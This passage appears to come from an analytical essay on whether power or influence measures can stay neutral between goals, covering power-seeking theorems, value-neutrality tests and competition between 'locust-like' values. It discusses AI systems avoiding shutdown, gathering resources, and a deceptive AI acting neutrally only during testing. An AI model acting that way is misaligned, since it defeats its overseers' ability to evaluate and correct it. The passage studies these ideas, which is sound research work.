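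This is awkward for a plan to gather influence, because different measures agree most about the plans that bring one party closest to total control. Tarsney notes that one person's power does not have to reduce another's. If friends ordering a pizza are all too meek to object to any suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. But once they want different toppings and insist on them, one friend can be sure of getting their choice only if the others cannot prevent it. So a measure may come closest to treating goals neutrally in the situations where it most favors one person over others.

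### Doubts about counting goals

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow is more sceptical than Tarsney that power suits most goals. Gallow imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires assign a random number to every way the world could turn out. The numbers are independent and have the same expected value, and each is as likely to fall a given amount above that value as below it. If Sia has only one decision to make, it is just as likely to prefer option A to option B as the reverse, whatever the options are.

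Gallow does find three biases. When Sia has several options, and under a somewhat stronger assumption about her desires, she is more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. In one example with three options, her probabilities of choosing each are 38%, 33% and 29%. She also tends to preserve her present desires and to prefer choices that lead to more choices later. This last bias gives some support to empowerment and agrees with Tarsney's positive results. But Gallow denies that it is a bias towards power in any ordinary sense, and points out that more options take more effort to consider and can make other people resentful.

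Part of the disagreement is about how to describe outcomes. Inclusion and interiority both require that two different choices can lead to the same outcome. Gallow thinks that realistic outcomes include the choice itself, since an agent that loves calculating digits of π may dislike taking a break to seize resources. On that view, two choices never share an outcome, so one can compare their power only by relabelling outcomes. A formula can't be used to decide whether a house in the city is the same outcome when the family sold the farm to get it, because that depends on what matters to the family.

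Gallow also considers defining power as the ability to pursue one's own ends without cost. This makes power valuable by definition, but the same would be true of birthday candles if they were defined as cost-free. Nobody could recognize such power without knowing the person's ends, either. The designer of an influence measure therefore faces a hard choice between a measure tied to a person's ends, which is reliably useful to that person but favors some ends over others, and one that counts options, which is more neutral but can reward selling the farm.

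Some readers rejected Gallow's probability distribution over desires. In an online reply, Gallow asked which one they would use instead. That is a fair question, and it applies equally to anyone who defends an influence measure by saying it helps with most goals.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the way Turner and colleagues' theorems count states. The theorems imply that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, because shutdown is a single state and the alternatives contain several. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. By the same theorems, most reward functions now favour entering Dreamland. With independent random rewards, an agent that can settle in any of 999 Dreamland states has POWER of 0.999, compared with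 2/3 in a room with two states.

Defenders of the theorems could accept this result, but then designers could apparently make an AI harmless by telling it about Dreamland. The defenders could instead reply that counting one sheep is much like counting another. Thorstad is sympathetic to that reply but notes that it abandons the argument from counting states. An influence measure has the same problem, because it either counts its user's 999 ways of counting sheep separately or depends on somebody's judgement that they are all alike.

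Thorstad also doubts that shuffling an agent's values reveals much about any real agent. Somebody who helps an old woman across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead. If their values over those four outcomes are shuffled, some crime is the best choice in three quarters of cases, but it doesn't follow that they nearly became a criminal. In an earlier version of the argument, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about how designers choose goals, and that it is hard to prove something from nothing. The same is true of the farm, where Plan A includes the favourite for two thirds of imaginary families with shuffled preferences, but the AI is working for one real family that may have farmed the same land for a century.

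The more reassuring part of Thorstad's case applies less well to an AI that maximizes only an influence measure, because such an AI has no competing values to restrain it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but that is no reason to expect Thorstad to rob a bank, because people also care about fairness and the welfare of others. Thorstad thinks capable AI systems may be similar.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) responds to such criticisms by requiring a measure of power that doesn't use a distribution over goals. It studies a person who receives messages from an AI, and it excludes these distributions because that person has one utility function. This is a sensible way to analyse how advice affects someone with settled goals, but it is less help to people who want to gather influence because they don't yet know what their goals are.

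### Goals that are easier to serve

Even a neutral measure would not make the whole plan neutral if influence is easier to gather for some purposes than for others. Several of the eleven ways Christiano thinks the strategy-stealing assumption could fail involve this kind of imbalance. The most important is AI alignment. If designers can build capable AI systems only for simple goals, people with simple goals benefit. In a comment on Christiano's post, Lukas Finnveden describes this as an advantage for goals that are easy to check. Big organizations may also be much more effective when they pursue short-term metrics, and some ideologies may spread more easily regardless of their merits.

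Simple goals may also help groups cooperate. AI systems with explicit values could agree on a compromise, while people who have not decided what they want have no explicit values to negotiate over. Christiano expects this problem to be manageable, because people can divide what they gain together or hold a lottery for it.

Postponing a decision also puts people at a disadvantage, because flexible influence is harder to defend than influence with a fixed purpose. People who haven't decided what they want must survive until they do, and must keep talking to one another without being manipulated. A rival can threaten them with a plague or try to change their minds. An AI that wants paperclips has already decided, so it has less to protect.

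Differences in thrift and recklessness matter too. Suppose an unaligned AI with 1% of the world's resources devotes all of them to influencing the future, while humans devote a tenth of theirs. The AI then makes 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9%, of the total effort. Christiano considers this a one-time advantage that a majority might recover by taxing savers. In another of his examples, 1% of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, and the other 99% cannot copy that strategy.

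Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, proposed a direct test for some of these biases, which he called value-neutrality verification. It adapts attainable utility preservation. Let f be the procedure that an AI uses to turn a goal y into a plan f(y), let Y be a set of goals, and let V_y be how well a plan serves goal y. The test calculates how much the AI helps each goal, compared with doing nothing, and measures the spread:

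neutrality(f, Y) = standard deviation, over all y in Y, of V_y(f(y)) − V_y(do nothing).

A score of zero means that the AI helps every goal equally. Suppose a town might ask an AI to increase business profits, improve health or clean up a river, and each goal is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. An AI that would gain 0.3 on whichever goal it was given scores 0. One that would gain 0.6 on profits, 0.2 on health and 0.1 on the river has the same average gain but scores 0.22. A town that used the second AI for everything would gradually come to do more for its businesses than for its river, even if nobody had voted for that.

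The test measures what the AI can do for people, so it could detect a bias that the formula for influence misses. But somebody still has to choose a set of goals, put them on a common scale and decide what counts as doing nothing. Hubinger listed removing the need for a chosen set of goals as future work. The test also gives a perfect score to an AI that helps nobody. Commenters noted that if the set includes building perpetual motion machines, every AI will appear biased, because none can help with that. They also worried that a deceptive AI might behave neutrally only during the test.

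### Values that want only growth

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes the worry further in a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?* He supposes that people have solved alignment, so anyone can have a capable AI working for their values. He asks whether people with good values would still lose to others simply because of what they value.

His main example is a set of values he calls locust-like, which favour growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. If several groups were racing to settle the galaxies, the locusts among them might burn all of each galaxy they reached to travel 1% faster to the next. Groups that want to use galaxies for something, whether happy lives or paperclips, would defeat their own purpose by copying this. Those groups could agree to race less wastefully and all gain, but the locusts would refuse to join because they like the race.

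Less extreme versions may matter more. Carlsmith suggests that an agent may gain a competitive advantage by valuing growth for its own sake, so competition tends to push agents toward this. An AI whose final goal is to maximize its own wealth or influence values growth this way from the start. A group that builds such an AI to protect its share against unaligned rivals has built something close to the rival Carlsmith fears, and needs a reliable way to make it stop and hand over what it has gathered.

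Carlsmith concedes that the argument is a little unfair, because he can pick the rival from all possible value systems, and real competition may never produce it. He also doubts that competitiveness is a single quantity, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land. How much the locusts gain depends on facts about space travel and war that nobody knows yet. One commenter estimated that there is about an 80% chance that defence is easier than attack in space, and that ignoring locusts would reduce the future's value by about 20%.

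Stopping locusts is also risky, because preventing some agents from existing or growing takes a powerful authority that could become oppressive or stagnant. Carlsmith still thinks the best futures would need a good deal of this prevention. The authority would have to decide which values count as locust-like, so it could not be neutral between goals either.

### How far the defences reach

Christiano can answer many of these criticisms by pointing out that he never proposed a formula. In his replies to Wei Dai, he explains that the AI should gather resources its user considers useful and avoid harms the user considers serious. Both depend on the user's judgement on reflection, which may differ from what they would say today. The AI would fall back on whatever helps with a variety of long-term goals only in the worst case, where it understands nothing about its user.

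This handles the farm example well. An AI that knows the family would never want to sell keeps the farm, even though selling would increase the number of options. This also handles the hospital and sheep examples well, because a person can recognize that two options are nearly the same without a rule for counting them. It protects bystanders only if the user would regard harming them as seriously bad.

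But the answer works by giving up neutrality between possible goals. The AI acts for its user and decides which resources are worth having based on what that user already cares about. Christiano can accept this because he wants only to keep the user's own future choices open. People who hoped to gather influence before specifying any values can't use this defence.

It also depends on the AI knowing what the user would conclude on reflection. Christiano argued that a user who expects other agents' resources to prove more useful would want the AI to gather those. Wei Dai answered by comparing the user to a person playing chess against a superhuman program. The player may know that the program is getting better positions but be unable to stop it without handing every move to another program that simply plays to win. Christiano's argument is reasonable when the AI can judge resources as well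 as its rivals can and is trying to do what the user wants. Christiano considers alignment the most likely point of failure.

Another defence is that a measure need only be roughly neutral over a wide range of goals. Hubinger, for instance, accepts that some procedures work better for some goals, and asks designers to avoid this as far as they can. Whether rough neutrality is enough depends partly on whether the bias compounds. Suppose two groups start with equal resources. If one gets a single 10% bonus and both then grow at the same rate, that group will always have about 52% of the total. If it instead grows by 5% a year while the other grows by 3%, it will have 87% after a century.

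The damage also depends on how hard the AI maximizes the measure. A measure that covers 95 of the 100 things people care about is a good guide for modest improvements. But by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument, an AI that maximizes it without limit may drive the other five to their minimum. A well-chosen cap or quantilizer can prevent much of this damage, but it doesn't make the measure more neutral.

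Heitzig and Potham's total is deliberately biased towards people with few options. Many people would prefer it to a plain sum, under which one person could lose their last choice so that someone else can have more. But this bias reflects a view about how to distribute power fairly, so people who adopt the total have already answered one of the questions they might have hoped to leave until later.
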